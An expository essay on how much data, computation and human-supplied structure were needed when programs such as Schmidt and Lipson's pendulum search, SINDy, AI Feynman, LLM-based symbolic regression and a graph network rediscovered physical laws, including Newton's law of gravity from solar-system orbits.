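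The program could also reuse terms from equations it had already found. Schmidt and Lipson started the double-pendulum search with terms from the pendulum and the two-mass oscillator, after substituting the new variables and randomising the constants. This cut the search time from 30–40 hours to 7–8 hours, which they call nearly an order of magnitude, though it is closer to a factor of four or five. The search used the same recording, so here the reused terms saved computation rather than data.

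The recovered formula described one particular double pendulum:

*k*₁*ω*₁² + *k*₂*ω*₂² + *k*₃*ω*₁*ω*₂ cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) − *k*₄ cos *θ*₁ − *k*₅ cos *θ*₂,

with five numbers that depend on the masses and lengths of its arms. To find out how, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with random masses and lengths, refitted the five numbers to each one, and searched for formulas connecting them to the masses and lengths. Each of these searches took less than 30 seconds. The number 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity, appeared as the one constant common to all of them. A law covering every double pendulum therefore needed many more trajectories than the first search did, and people had to name mass and length as the quantities that mattered.

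### The bit count

Section S6 of the supplement puts the number of possible formulas at roughly 10¹⁰⁸, ignoring the values of constants. Singling out one of them takes

log₂(10¹⁰⁸) = 108 × 3.32 ≈ 359 bits.

The double-pendulum recording has 1,520 samples of four variables. If each number is good to 8 bits, or one part in 256 of its range, the recording holds

1,520 × 4 × 8 = 48,640 bits,

about 135 times as many as the search needed. Each sample would have to supply only a quarter of a bit about which formula is right.

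This comparison is rough. The samples are correlated, because each one comes only a moment after the last and is largely predictable from it, and smoothing increases the correlation. Some of the 8 bits record noise. The constants also take bits to specify. One of the five can be set to 1 without changing the law, and by the rule in the previous section, each of the other four needs about 5 bits, half of log₂ 1,520.

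The figure of 10¹⁰⁸ is also uncertain. It assumes seven choices at each of 128 steps. Five operations, four variables and a constant would give ten choices per step, which makes 10¹²⁸ formulas, or 425 bits. But many of these are the same formula written differently, and a learner that prefers short formulas needs fewer bits for a short law. At ten choices per piece, the 32 pieces of the energy law take about 106 bits, plus some more to record how they fit together.

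None of these corrections is clearly large enough to eliminate the 135 to 1 margin, so the recording probably contained more than enough information to identify the law. How much more is unknown, because Schmidt and Lipson did not report trying the double pendulum with fewer than the 1,520 samples they used. Computation was the tighter constraint. A machine that tested a billion formulas a second would need 10⁹⁹ seconds to test them all, and the search finished in a day or two only because partly correct formulas scored better than random ones.

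The count also depends on limits that people set. A contributor to Phys-L, a mailing list for physics teachers, argued in *Natural laws from experimental data* (2021) that a search with no prior knowledge is completely unconstrained and that no finite amount of data can complete it. This is slightly too strong, since Solomonoff's scheme has infinitely many hypotheses and still learns, but its preference for short programs is itself a built-in assumption. People made the pendulum program's search finite by allowing only five operations and 128 steps.

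### What people supplied

By choosing the variables, the researchers could decide roughly which kind of law the program would find before the search began. According to Schmidt and Lipson, supplying only positions forces the search towards a formula for the shape of the path, and for the pendulum it found a circle. Adding velocities biases the search towards energy laws, and adding accelerations biases it towards equations of motion. With accelerations, the program found the equivalent of Newton's second law for the single mass and the pendulum. Using angles also meant that someone had already noticed that each arm is rigid and swings in a plane, which reduces many marker positions to two numbers. Columbia Engineering (2022), which Lipson later joined, acknowledged that the software could find laws "only if the variables were identified in advance".

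Sine and cosine were on the list of operations because they belong in pendulum equations. When Schmidt and Lipson removed cosine, the program replaced it with a sine shifted by a quarter turn. When they removed both, it returned

*ω*² + 9.7108*θ*² − 0.7042*θ*⁴,

which imitates the cosine with powers of the angle. This is a respectable result for a program with no trigonometry. Measured from the bottom of the swing, the two angle terms come to 19.7 at 90 degrees, where the true value is 19.6. But for a pendulum balanced upside down they give 27.2, and the true value is 39.2. The substitute works as a description of the swings it was fitted to and fails as a law for all of them.

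People also chose which motions to record. For small swings, an angle in radians is almost equal to its sine. The two differ by half a percent at 10 degrees and by about 9 percent at 40 degrees. The program returned the simpler small-angle expression until the recording included swings of roughly 40 degrees to either side.

Schmidt and Lipson had to choose the data for the double pendulum more carefully. Given only chaotic, high-energy motion, the search settled on conservation of angular momentum, which has a shorter formula than the energy law and is nearly true when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. Given only gentle swings, it settled on small-angle approximations that treated the arms' energies as separate. It found the exact energy law only when Schmidt and Lipson combined both kinds of recording. Another thousand samples of chaotic motion might not have helped, for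 the same reason that a longer video of the apple does not reveal Newton's gravity.

Lipson made more modest claims in interviews than in the paper. He told Physics World, in *Algorithm discovers physical laws* (2009), that humans are still needed to choose the data and the building blocks, and to "give meaning to the results". *Deep Data Dives Discover Natural Laws*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise described the program as starting with some indication of which variables to consider.

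### Hillar and Sommer's proof

A more technical criticism concerns the scoring rule. Christopher Hillar, a mathematician, and Friedrich Sommer, a theoretical neuroscientist, tried to work out what the program had calculated from the paper and its supplement. In *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (2012), they prove that the scoring rule, as published, gives every formula the same score when a system has more than two variables.

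Take any two variables *x* and *y*, and let *r* be the measured ratio of their changes, d*x*/d*y*. With more than two variables, the supplement does not hold *y* fixed when it works out how *f* changes with *x*. It lets *y* change as it does in the recording, and does the same with the roles reversed:

δ*f*/δ*y* = ∂*f*/∂*y* + *r* × ∂*f*/∂*x*,

δ*f*/δ*x* = ∂*f*/∂*x* + (1/*r*) × ∂*f*/∂*y*.

Multiplying the second line by *r* gives the first, so the predicted ratio, δ*f*/δ*y* divided by δ*f*/δ*x*, is *r* for any *f*. The score then compares the measured ratio with itself. Every formula gets a perfect score, so the evolutionary search has no basis for choosing between them. The supplement includes this calculation for the double pendulum's energy and presents the agreement as a sign that the method is correct. Hillar and Sommer also calculated the published score on Schmidt and Lipson's own recording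 of the single mass, and it was flat, as the proof requires.

Since the program did find laws, it must have used some other rule. Hillar and Sommer think it probably used ordinary partial derivatives, as in the pendulum example above, and looked for formulas in which

(∂*f*/∂*y*) / (∂*f*/∂*x*) ± (d*x*/d*t*) / (d*y*/d*t*)

is close to zero. On the recording of the single mass, this version peaked at the right formula. The supplement says that the researchers varied the signs to change the type of law they were searching for, and Hillar and Sommer argue that either sign brings in physics.

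Let *x* be a position and *y* its velocity *v*. With the plus sign, the condition becomes

(∂*f*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) + (∂*f*/∂*v*)(d*v*/d*t*) = 0.

The energy satisfies this because of Hamilton's equations, a reformulation of Newton's mechanics. So does any function of the energy, such as its square, and only the preference for short formulas singles out the energy itself. With the minus sign, suppose that *f* is kinetic energy minus potential energy, ½*mv*² − *V*(*x*), which physicists call the Lagrangian. The condition then reduces to

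*m* d*v*/d*t* = −d*V*/d*x*,

which is Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the claim of no prior knowledge about physics "appears to be false".

Their argument is stronger for the minus sign than for the plus. By the chain rule of calculus, the left side of the plus condition is the rate at which *f* changes over time, so for a single mass or a simple pendulum, a good score requires only that *f* stay constant. This condition helps the program a great deal by specifying what kind of thing a law is, but it would apply equally to a conserved quantity in chemistry or ecology. The minus condition has no such general meaning, and someone who did not know mechanics would have little reason to try it.

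The program's calculation for the double pendulum is less clear. Hillar and Sommer's condition treats one position and its velocity at a time, and the true energy of a double pendulum does not satisfy it exactly, because one term multiplies the velocities of the two arms. The supplement, which mentions two linked pairs of variables in a system with four, can also be read in a way that avoids this problem. If the program compared a variable from one pair with a variable from the other, the ratios would not cancel, and a perfect score would again mean only that *f* stays constant. But the supplement's example compares two variables within the same pair, where everything cancels.

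Hillar and Sommer first circulated their criticism in 2009, and a bibliography of genetic programming lists a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. *Science*, which had published the original paper, declined to publish the criticism as a technical comment. Schmidt and Lipson's 2010 chapter gives the score in its two-variable form, to which the proof does not apply. They repeated the claim that the program had no prior knowledge in their *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*.

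### After the pendulums

Schmidt and Lipson turned the method into a program called Eureqa, which other scientists could run on their own data. They estimated that, in the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the law and roughly with the square of the number of variables, so larger problems were likely to take a long time. A later report in Communications of the ACM describes work with Eureqa on how yeast cells break down sugar. The researchers scored competing models partly at the points where their predictions disagreed most, which Lipson considered the most efficient kind of experiment. Pat Langley, who had worked on discovery programs since the early 1980s, thought the work was technically solid but noted that the yeast model had only seven dimensions.

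Lipson also described a case with no known answer to check against. The program searched measurements of metabolism from the laboratory of Gurol Suel, a biologist in Texas, and found two short formulas whose values stayed constant and which accurately predicted new data. Lipson told Communications of the ACM that neither the programmers nor Suel had any idea what the formulas meant.

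## How few measurements are enough when the possible terms are listed in advance?

The pendulum program needed more than a day for the double pendulum because it had to assemble each formula from small pieces by trial and error. If a scientist can list every term the law might contain, the computer only has to find which terms belong and how much weight each one has. Ordinary statistics can do that in seconds, sometimes from a few dozen numbers, provided the right terms are on the list.

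*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) described a method of this kind called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). "Sparse" means nearly all the listed terms have a weight of zero, which the method assumes is true of most physical laws.

### A table of candidate terms

Take the falling apple again, with height *h* and velocity *v*, and suppose that air resistance matters. The program makes a table with a row for each moment and a column for each candidate term, such as 1, *h*, *v*, *h*², *hv* and *v*². It also estimates how fast *v* is changing at each moment. Then it looks for six weights for which

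d*v*/d*t* = *w*₁ + *w*₂*h* + *w*₃*v* + *w*₄*h*² + *w*₅*hv* + *w*₆*v*²

holds as nearly as possible in every row. The right answer is −9.8 for the constant, a small positive weight for *v*², and zero for the other four.

Least squares, the standard way of fitting such weights, almost never gives an exact zero, because measurement errors leave a little weight on every term. SINDy therefore sets every weight below a cutoff to zero, refits the others and repeats, for ten rounds in the published code. The user must choose the cutoff, for example by checking the resulting equations on withheld data. A cutoff of 0.1 would delete the air resistance term from the apple's equation, because that term's weight is about 0.008 when measured in metres and seconds.

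The best-known test of the method uses the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. It is chaotic, but its equations are short:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*),

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*,

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*.

Brunton and colleagues simulated the system for 100 time units and recorded it every thousandth of a unit, which gives 100,000 samples. Their list held every product of *x*, *y* and *z* up to the fifth power, 56 terms for each equation and 168 in all. Only seven of the 168 belong. With moderate noise, SINDy found exactly those seven:

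d*x*/d*t* = −10.00*x* + 10.00*y*,

d*y*/d*t* = 28.00*x* − 1.00*y* − 1.00*xz*,

d*z*/d*t* = 1.00*xy* − 2.67*z*.

The weights were within 0.03 percent of the true values. Each round of fitting takes roughly 300 million multiplications (100,000 × 56²), so a laptop could finish in seconds.

Listing the possible terms in advance supplies much of the information needed to find the law. There are about 660 billion ways to choose seven terms out of 168, so picking the right ones takes about 39 bits. By Schmidt and Lipson's count, the pendulum program's search space was 359 bits.

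The 100,000 samples were also far more than strictly necessary. Each equation has 56 unknown weights and each sample gives one condition on them, so with perfect measurements 56 well-spread samples would determine them all. The remaining samples help average out noise.

### Where the noise enters

Brunton and colleagues added noise to the rates of change and left *x*, *y* and *z* exact. This is the easier case because random errors in the rates largely cancel over 100,000 rows, and the rates are large (*x* initially changes at 150 per time unit). The equations kept the right form even at the highest noise setting, 10. When the noise did become too strong, wrong terms appeared before the weights of the right ones had drifted far.

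A real instrument usually measures positions, and the program has to work out the rates from them. If each position has an error σ, the usual estimate from the samples on either side has an error of

√2 × σ / (2 × 0.001) ≈ 707σ.

An error of only 0.01 in *x* then becomes an error of 7 in its rate of change. Smoothing the data first reduces this error. Brunton and colleagues did this for another system, where they added noise to the measured positions. SINDy also found the right terms for that system, but some of the weights were wrong by almost 8 percent.

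### Twenty-one years of fur records

The smallest data set is in *Ensemble-SINDy* (Fasel, Kutz and colleagues, 2022), which modifies the method for short and noisy recordings. The program fits the equations many times, each time to a random resample of the data that contains about 63 percent of the original rows, some more than once. It then counts how often each term survives. In one set of tests, it made 100 fits and dropped any term that appeared in fewer than 60. It can also leave out a random part of the list of possible terms each time, which quickly reveals unnecessary terms.

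Fasel and colleagues applied this to the Hudson Bay Company's yearly counts of lynx and hare pelts from 1900 to 1920. Ecologists describe such populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which hares *H* breed and lynxes *L* eat them:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − *bHL*,

d*L*/d*t* = *cHL* − *dL*.

The list contained every product of *H* and *L* up to degree three, ten terms for each equation. Given 21 counts of each species, the program selected the four Lotka–Volterra terms in seconds. Choosing four terms out of 20 takes about 12 bits of information, so it is plausible that 42 rough numbers were enough.

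However, nobody knows the true equations for these animals, and the result counts as correct because it matches the textbook equations. The researchers had also decided beforehand to model only two species, which left out the hares' food and the trappers' habits.

Fasel and colleagues tested how noise affects the program's results, using data simulated from five known partial differential equations. These equations describe quantities that vary over space as well as time, such as waves and chemical concentrations. A noise level of 100 percent means that the typical error is as large as the typical signal. Their table gives the share of trials in which the program found exactly the right terms.

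| Equation | Noise level | One fit | Many fits combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviscid Burgers | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| Reaction–diffusion | 20% | 0% | 99.5% |

The program can tolerate this much noise partly because it never differentiates the noisy data. It multiplies both sides of the candidate equation by a smooth bump that falls to zero at the edges of a small patch, then integrates over the patch. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from the data to the bump, whose derivatives are known exactly. The integral also averages many measurements in each patch, so the method needs a dense grid of measurements to achieve this tolerance.

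Choosing which measurements to take also helps. In a test on the Lorenz system, the program compared its fitted equations' forecasts from 200 possible starting points and collected new data from the point where they differed most. After 80 such steps, it had estimated the weights much more closely and found the right terms more often than with randomly chosen starting points.

### Splitting a formula into smaller ones

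SINDy can only add up terms from its list. Many laws of physics are fractions or contain square roots, and there are too many possible combinations to list. In *AI Feynman* (2019), the MIT physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark instead had their program use properties that formulas in physics often have. They tested it on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, giving it a table of numbers for each equation and the units of every quantity.

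Units alone can nearly determine a formula. The energy stored in a spring depends on its stiffness *k*, in kilograms per second squared, and on how far it is stretched, *x*, in metres. Energy has units of kilogram metres squared per second squared, and the only product of powers of *k* and *x* with those units is *kx*², so the program only has to find the constant in front, which is one half.

Newton's law of gravity was much harder, because the table gave the positions of the two bodies and not the distance between them:

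*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / [(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² + (*z*₁ − *z*₂)²].

This formula has nine variables. Dividing the masses by *m*₁ and the lengths by *x*₁ leaves six ratios without units. The program then trained a neural network to estimate the force at points missing from the table. When it increased both *y* coordinates by the same amount, the predicted force did not change, so only their difference matters. The same was true of the *z* coordinates, which left four variables. Another test showed that the remaining formula is a product of two parts, one containing only the ratio of the masses and the other only the positions. The reciprocal of the second part is a simple polynomial, which least squares can fit.

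When none of these tests applies, the program tries all strings of symbols, starting with the shortest. Every simplification shortens the string left to find, so the search takes less time.

Udrescu and Tegmark repeatedly cut each data set to a tenth of its size until the program failed. Of the 51 equations from the first volume of the lectures, 39 needed only ten points, nine needed 100 and two needed 1,000. The table of results lists a million points for the gravity equation, although elsewhere the paper gives the size of each data set as 100,000 rows.

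Gravity was not the most complicated law on the list, and a comparison with Coulomb's law for the force between two electric charges shows what made it expensive. Coulomb's law,

*F* = *q*₁*q*₂ / (4π*εr*²),

is also an inverse-square law, but here the researchers supplied the distance *r* as a variable. The program needed ten points. Supplying one well-chosen variable in place of six coordinates therefore reduced the data requirement by a factor of about 100,000.

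Coulomb's law also tolerated 1,000 times more noise than the law of gravity. Udrescu and Tegmark added errors to the quantity that the formula had to predict and increased them tenfold at a time. AI Feynman still recovered Coulomb's law with errors of 1 percent, but it recovered gravity only with errors of up to 0.001 percent. It recovered almost half of all the equations at 1 percent, and none is recorded as recovered at 10 percent. These limits are far below those in the Ensemble-SINDy table, because AI Feynman has to build the formula itself and checks each step against a strict error limit. Its neural network also adds errors, even when the data are perfect.

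| System | Observations | Structure supplied | Computation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, simulated | 100,000 samples of three variables and their rates of change | 56 possible terms per equation | ten rounds of least squares | all seven terms |
| Lynx and hare pelts | 21 yearly counts of each | two species, ten possible terms per equation | seconds | Lotka–Volterra terms |
| Coulomb's law | 10 points | units, distance | under 2 hours | exact formula |
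| Gravity from coordinates | up to 1,000,000 points | units, tests for symmetry and separate parts | about 100 minutes | exact formula |

AI Feynman solved all 100 equations. Eureqa, the commercial successor to the pendulum program, solved 71 of them when given 300 points each. But Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned AI Feynman on these equations, so they treated 20 harder ones, chosen afterwards, as the real test. AI Feynman solved 18 of those and Eureqa solved three. Without information about units, AI Feynman still solved 93 of the original 100, because its neural network could find many of the same simplifications, though more slowly. Its success rate fell to 67 percent on another set of fairly arbitrary formulas, which seldom have the symmetries and separate parts that the program looks for.

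### When the supplied structure is wrong

According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), SINDy can identify the equations if the researchers have measured the right variables and the list of possible terms can express the true law. Someone investigating an unknown system cannot be sure of either condition. Fasel and colleagues recommend starting with a short list and extending it until the equations are simple and accurate.

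A missing term may go unnoticed if the data cover a narrow range, as with the pendulum program's substitute for the cosine. Suppose an enzyme breaks down a substance at the rate *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount present. A list of powers of *x* does not contain this fraction, but *x* − *x*² + *x*³ is within 1 percent of it when *x* is below 0.2. Programmers can allow for fractions by multiplying the equation by 1 + *x*, which puts the rate of change on both sides. This makes the result very sensitive to noise, but *SINDy-PI* (Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton, 2020) made the approach several orders of magnitude more tolerant of it.

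Adding more terms to the list can also cause problems. Brunton and colleagues found that SINDy recovered a linear system of three variables when the list included terms up to second or third powers. When the list went up to fourth and fifth powers, combinations of the extra terms could match the right ones on the recorded trajectory, and the program no longer found a unique answer.

The choice of coordinates can decide whether a short list is possible at all. For a pendulum one metre long, the equation for the angle *θ* has a single term on the right:

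d²*θ*/d*t*² = −9.8 sin *θ*.

If someone records the bob's horizontal position *x* and velocity *v* instead, the same motion obeys

d*v*/d*t* = −9.8*x*√(1 − *x*²) − *xv*²/(1 − *x*²).

The pendulum is the same, but no finite list of powers of *x* and *v* contains this law. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) called the need for suitable coordinates a key limitation of earlier methods and trained a network to find coordinates and equations together.

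An unmeasured variable causes even more trouble. In the Lorenz system, *x* changes at a rate of 10(*y* − *x*). If *x* is −8, that rate is 150 when *y* is 7 and −20 when *y* is −10, so no formula in *x* alone can give the rate. A program could work out *y* from *x* and its rate of change. To get *z*, it would also need the second derivative of *x* and have to divide by *x*, which magnifies the noise when *x* is close to zero.

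Brunton and colleagues' study of water or air flowing past a cylinder shows how much can depend on choices of this kind. The flow sheds regular vortices, and fluid dynamicists took nearly thirty years to explain how equations with only squared terms could produce behaviour that seemed to require cubes. The simulation tracked 292,500 numbers at each moment. The researchers reduced these to three: *x* and *y* for the two most energetic patterns in the flow, and *z* for the slow shift in its average. SINDy then found equations with only squared terms, such as

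d*x*/d*t* = *μx* − *ωy* + *Axz*,

along with some small extra terms. However, the third variable came from the same theoretical work that had finally resolved the puzzle, so the researchers supplied an important part of the answer.

The result also depended on which recordings Brunton and colleagues used. Once the vortices settle into their regular rhythm, *z* stays equal to *x*² + *y*², so the term *Axz* has the same value as *Ax*(*x*² + *y*²), which is cubic. When they left out recordings of the flow before it settled, SINDy returned the cubic version. More data from the settled flow could not have corrected this, because both equations fit it equally well.

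Even an awkward choice of units can make a search fail. AI Feynman failed to find two of the harder equations, one of which contained the factor 1/(4π*ε*). After the program had removed the units, it still needed seven symbols to write 4π. With about 15 symbols to choose from, those seven multiply the number of possible strings by up to 15⁷, or 170 million. The full search would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. Udrescu and Tegmark noted that the program could have found the formula quickly if they had written the factor as a single constant, as physicists often do, and added a symbol for squaring.

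### Formulas that no textbook contains

Since 2024, many researchers have used large language models to propose formulas and ordinary fitting programs to set the constants. Language models are trained on physics textbooks, so they may recognise a famous equation from its variable names without using the data. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that high scores on older tests may partly reflect such recall.

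Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built 239 tasks to make recall less useful. For 111 of them they rearranged Feynman's equations. The lectures give the energy of an oscillator as *E* = ¼*m*(*ω*² + *ω*₀²)*x*², and one task asks for the frequency instead:

*ω* = √(4*E*/(*mx*²) − *ω*₀²).

The other 128 tasks add an invented term to a standard model from physics, chemistry, biology or materials science. For example, a chemical might decay at a rate proportional to its concentration *A*, plus a term such as sin(√*A*). Each of these tasks has 5,000 samples, including 500 from the end of the range that serve as an out-of-distribution test.

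The systems received the data, the variable names and a description of the problem, and could call a language model 1,000 times per task. A formula counted as right if its form was right, whatever its constants. Another language model judged this, and agreed with human judges on about 95 percent of a sample. The best system found the right form for 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations. The highest score on invented equations in any one field was 28.1 percent, in materials science. Across all fields, the best system solved about 14 percent of the invented equations.

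Without the data, the language models solved at most 7 percent of the rearranged equations and almost none of the invented ones. These scores were low partly because Shojaee and colleagues had removed rearranged equations that a small model could guess. The scores still confirm that the remaining tasks require the measurements.

The low scores are probably not due to a shortage of data, because 5,000 samples from a numerical solver are ample by the standards of SINDy or AI Feynman. The systems often fitted the data well with the wrong formula. In materials science, one of them predicted every test point to within 10 percent on 88 percent of the tasks, but found the right form on only 20 percent. Every method did worse outside the range it had been fitted to, but the systems that found the right form more often tended to predict better there.

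Shojaee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Later papers have also mostly compared search methods rather than tried the strongest models. *RISR* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter language model searching for formulas on its own came within 1 percent of the data on 7.75 percent of the invented tasks. *L2G-SR* (2026), which used two smaller models, reports success rates for an established method ranging from 7 percent of tasks in physics to 60 percent in materials science. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether the formulas themselves were right, and all the methods it compared scored in single digits. These figures show that the tasks are hard for small models with many samples, but not how well the best current models would do.

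LLM-SRBench takes its data from solvers rather than instruments, so its scores do not measure tolerance to noise. Older kinds of program have also had discouraging results on tests closer to working science. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a trial in which most of 12 methods did poorly on 28 data sets from cosmology. *Call for Action* (2025) almost doubled the number of programs in SRBench, the field's main shared test, and asked other researchers to help keep it current.

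Some newer systems use the language model to direct a conventional search rather than to write the formula. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compared three arrangements on Feynman's equations by the share of predictions within 10 percent of the true value. The conventional program PySR reached 92 percent alone and 96 percent with a language model adjusting its search. A language model that wrote the equations itself reached 89 percent and used about five times as much text as the one adjusting the search. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between equations. In *Think like a Scientist* (2026), the language model runs physics-based tools that look for structure in the data before it proposes an equation, much as AI Feynman looked for symmetries before trying strings of symbols.

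## How much physics was built in when gravity was recovered from orbits?

AI Feynman recovered Newton's law of gravity from a table that already listed the masses of the two bodies and the force between them. Astronomers can't measure either directly and have to infer both from how planets and moons move. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried this harder problem on the solar system. Their program recovered the inverse-square law and the masses of 30 bodies relative to the Sun. The researchers hadn't given it those masses or the gravitational constant, but they had built in most of the rest of Newton's mechanics.

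### Thirty years of the solar system

Lemos and colleagues took their data from Horizons, NASA's online service for the positions of bodies in the solar system. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms) at half-hour steps from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained the program on the first 30 years, about 526,000 snapshots, and kept the last three years for checking. With three components of acceleration for each body in each snapshot, the program had about 49 million numbers to match.

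These data are calculated positions rather than telescope readings, although Lemos and colleagues describe them as real and noisy. Horizons integrates the known equations of motion, starting from values that NASA's astronomers have adjusted to fit the observations. It can therefore give a position for Saturn's small moon Phoebe every half hour, though nobody observes Phoebe that often. This means the data had already been smoothed using the law that the program had to find.

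The program was a graph network, a neural network that treats things as nodes and the influences between them as links. It had one node per body and one link for each of the 465 pairs. For every pair, the same small neural network took the displacement between the two bodies and their unknown masses, and returned a force. The program added up the forces on each body and divided by its mass:

*a*ᵢ = (1/*m*ᵢ) × Σ *F*(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ),

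where the sum runs over all the other bodies *j*. Training adjusted the network and the masses together until the calculated accelerations matched the recorded ones. The researchers set the Sun's mass to 1, because doubling every mass and every force would change no acceleration.

The program can learn masses in this way because, by Newton's third law, two bodies pull on each other equally hard. The Moon's acceleration towards the Earth is 81 times the Earth's acceleration towards the Moon, so the Earth has 81 times the Moon's mass. However, a body's mass doesn't affect its own acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from how the body moves others. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and the program estimated their masses poorly. On average, the program's mass estimates were off by 9.1 percent.

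The network's accelerations had a mean squared relative error of about 0.2 percent, which means that a typical acceleration was wrong by 4 or 5 percent. Its forecasts followed the planets for a few months and then drifted away. Lemos and colleagues next recorded the network's force for 500 randomly chosen pairs and moments, and gave these to the symbolic regression program PySR. After more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and length was

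**F** = −*G* *M*₁ *M*₂ **r** / *r*³,

where **r** is the displacement and *r* its length. This is Newton's law, since **r**/*r*³ has size 1/*r*². When they put the formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 percent. Over the three years of withheld data, the forecasts were then as good as those of Newton's law with the true masses. The formula did better than the network it came from because something so short cannot reproduce the network's many small errors.

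Searching for formulas directly in the orbits would have taken orders of magnitude longer. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020), which introduced the two-stage method, gives an example of the saving. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions, and there are a billion candidate formulas for each. A direct search has to consider every pair of formulas, or 10¹⁸ combinations. If a neural network learns the two functions first, the computer can search for each one separately and consider only two billion formulas in total.

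### What the program still had to find

| Supplied in advance | How it entered the program |
|---|---|
| Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration | each body's total force is divided by its mass |
| Newton's third law, equal and opposite forces | one force per pair, with its sign reversed for the other body |
| Forces act between pairs and add up | one link per pair, and a sum over links |
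| Independence from place | only displacements go in, never positions |
| Independence from direction | a random rotation of the whole system at every training step |
| Convenient quantities | logarithms of distance for the network, the distance *r* for PySR |

These assumptions settle most of the law of gravity. Imagine turning a pair of bodies about the line that joins them. Nothing about the pair changes, so if direction does not matter, the force cannot change either, and it has to point along that line. Only its strength is left, as some function *f*(*r*, *m*₁, *m*₂) that stays the same when the two masses swap places. The program had to discover that

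*f* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*².

If someone also assumed that *f* was a product of whole-number powers between −3 and 3, there would be seven possible powers for the distance and seven for the masses, and choosing among the 49 formulas would take less than six bits. PySR was not given this restriction, but picking one formula out of 100 million still takes only 27 bits. PySR was also given the distance already calculated, the same help that made Coulomb's law much easier than gravity for AI Feynman.

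The orbits were also far more informative than the falling apple, whose distance from the Earth's centre changed by one part in six million. Neptune is 4.5 billion kilometres from the Sun, nearly 12,000 times as far as the Moon is from the Earth (384,000 kilometres). Over that range of distances, an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law give very different forces.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions, and that their result was possible only because they assumed Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also say the result validates the method for unknown laws. That is harder to accept, because they were rediscovering a known law and knew which assumptions were right.

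### Where Kepler and Newton started

Johannes Kepler started with much less information. Tycho Brahe's records gave the planets' directions as seen from a moving Earth, but not their distances, and Kepler had no laws of motion to build on. He took years to establish that Mars moves in an ellipse. About a decade after publishing that result, he found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

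Isaac Newton inherited Kepler's results and Galileo's work on falling bodies, and supplied the laws of motion that Lemos and colleagues built into their program. With those laws in hand, the inverse square takes two lines. A planet that moves in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². By Kepler's rule *T*² = *kr*³, so

*a* = 4π²*r* / (*kr*³) = (4π²/*k*) / *r*².

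Two planets are enough to show that gravity follows an inverse-square law. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to complete an orbit, so its acceleration is 5.20/11.86², or about 1/27 of the Earth's, and 27 is 5.20 squared. If we assume the laws of motion, circular orbits and a force that varies as some power of distance, a handful of numbers fixes the exponent. The graph network's 49 million numbers were used to estimate the masses and to train a neural network with no built-in relation between force and distance. Newton met the same limit as the graph network when estimating masses, which he could do only for planets with known moons.

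*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) repeats Kepler's step with AI Feynman, which recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from the Rudolphine tables. In some experiments, the researchers helped it by transforming the angles or restricting the search to equations suitable for orbits. As with Horizons, the answer was already in the data, because Kepler had calculated the tables, which he published in 1627, from the ellipses he found two decades earlier.

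Another program, AI-Noether, works on the step from Kepler's laws to Newton's. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes how it starts with a newly found formula and a set of accepted axioms, then finds the smallest set of extra axioms needed to derive the formula. Kepler's third law was one of its test cases. So far the program handles only polynomials, which excludes laws written as differential equations, such as most laws of motion.

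This step has been difficult for networks without Newton's laws built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the finding that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can predict orbits very accurately without representing the gravitational force.

### Forces in simulations, and a formula for dark matter

In the earlier work by Cranmer and colleagues, the graph network did not have to divide by a mass or obey Newton's third law, and the "message" passed between two particles could be any list of numbers. They trained it on simulations of four or eight particles moving in two or three dimensions under spring, electric or gravity-like forces.

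When each message between particles held 100 numbers, the network could predict accelerations, but the true force explained less than 4 percent of the variation in the messages in all eight simulations that the researchers compared. When they limited each message to as many numbers as there are dimensions of space, the true force explained at least 94 percent, and symbolic regression could extract the right formula in many cases. They also tried keeping all 100 numbers and penalising the network for using them. This worked almost perfectly for springs and gravity but failed for electric charges, where the force explained less than half a percent. So the researchers could read the law from the network only after limiting what it could pass between particles, and the reliable limit required knowing the number of dimensions.

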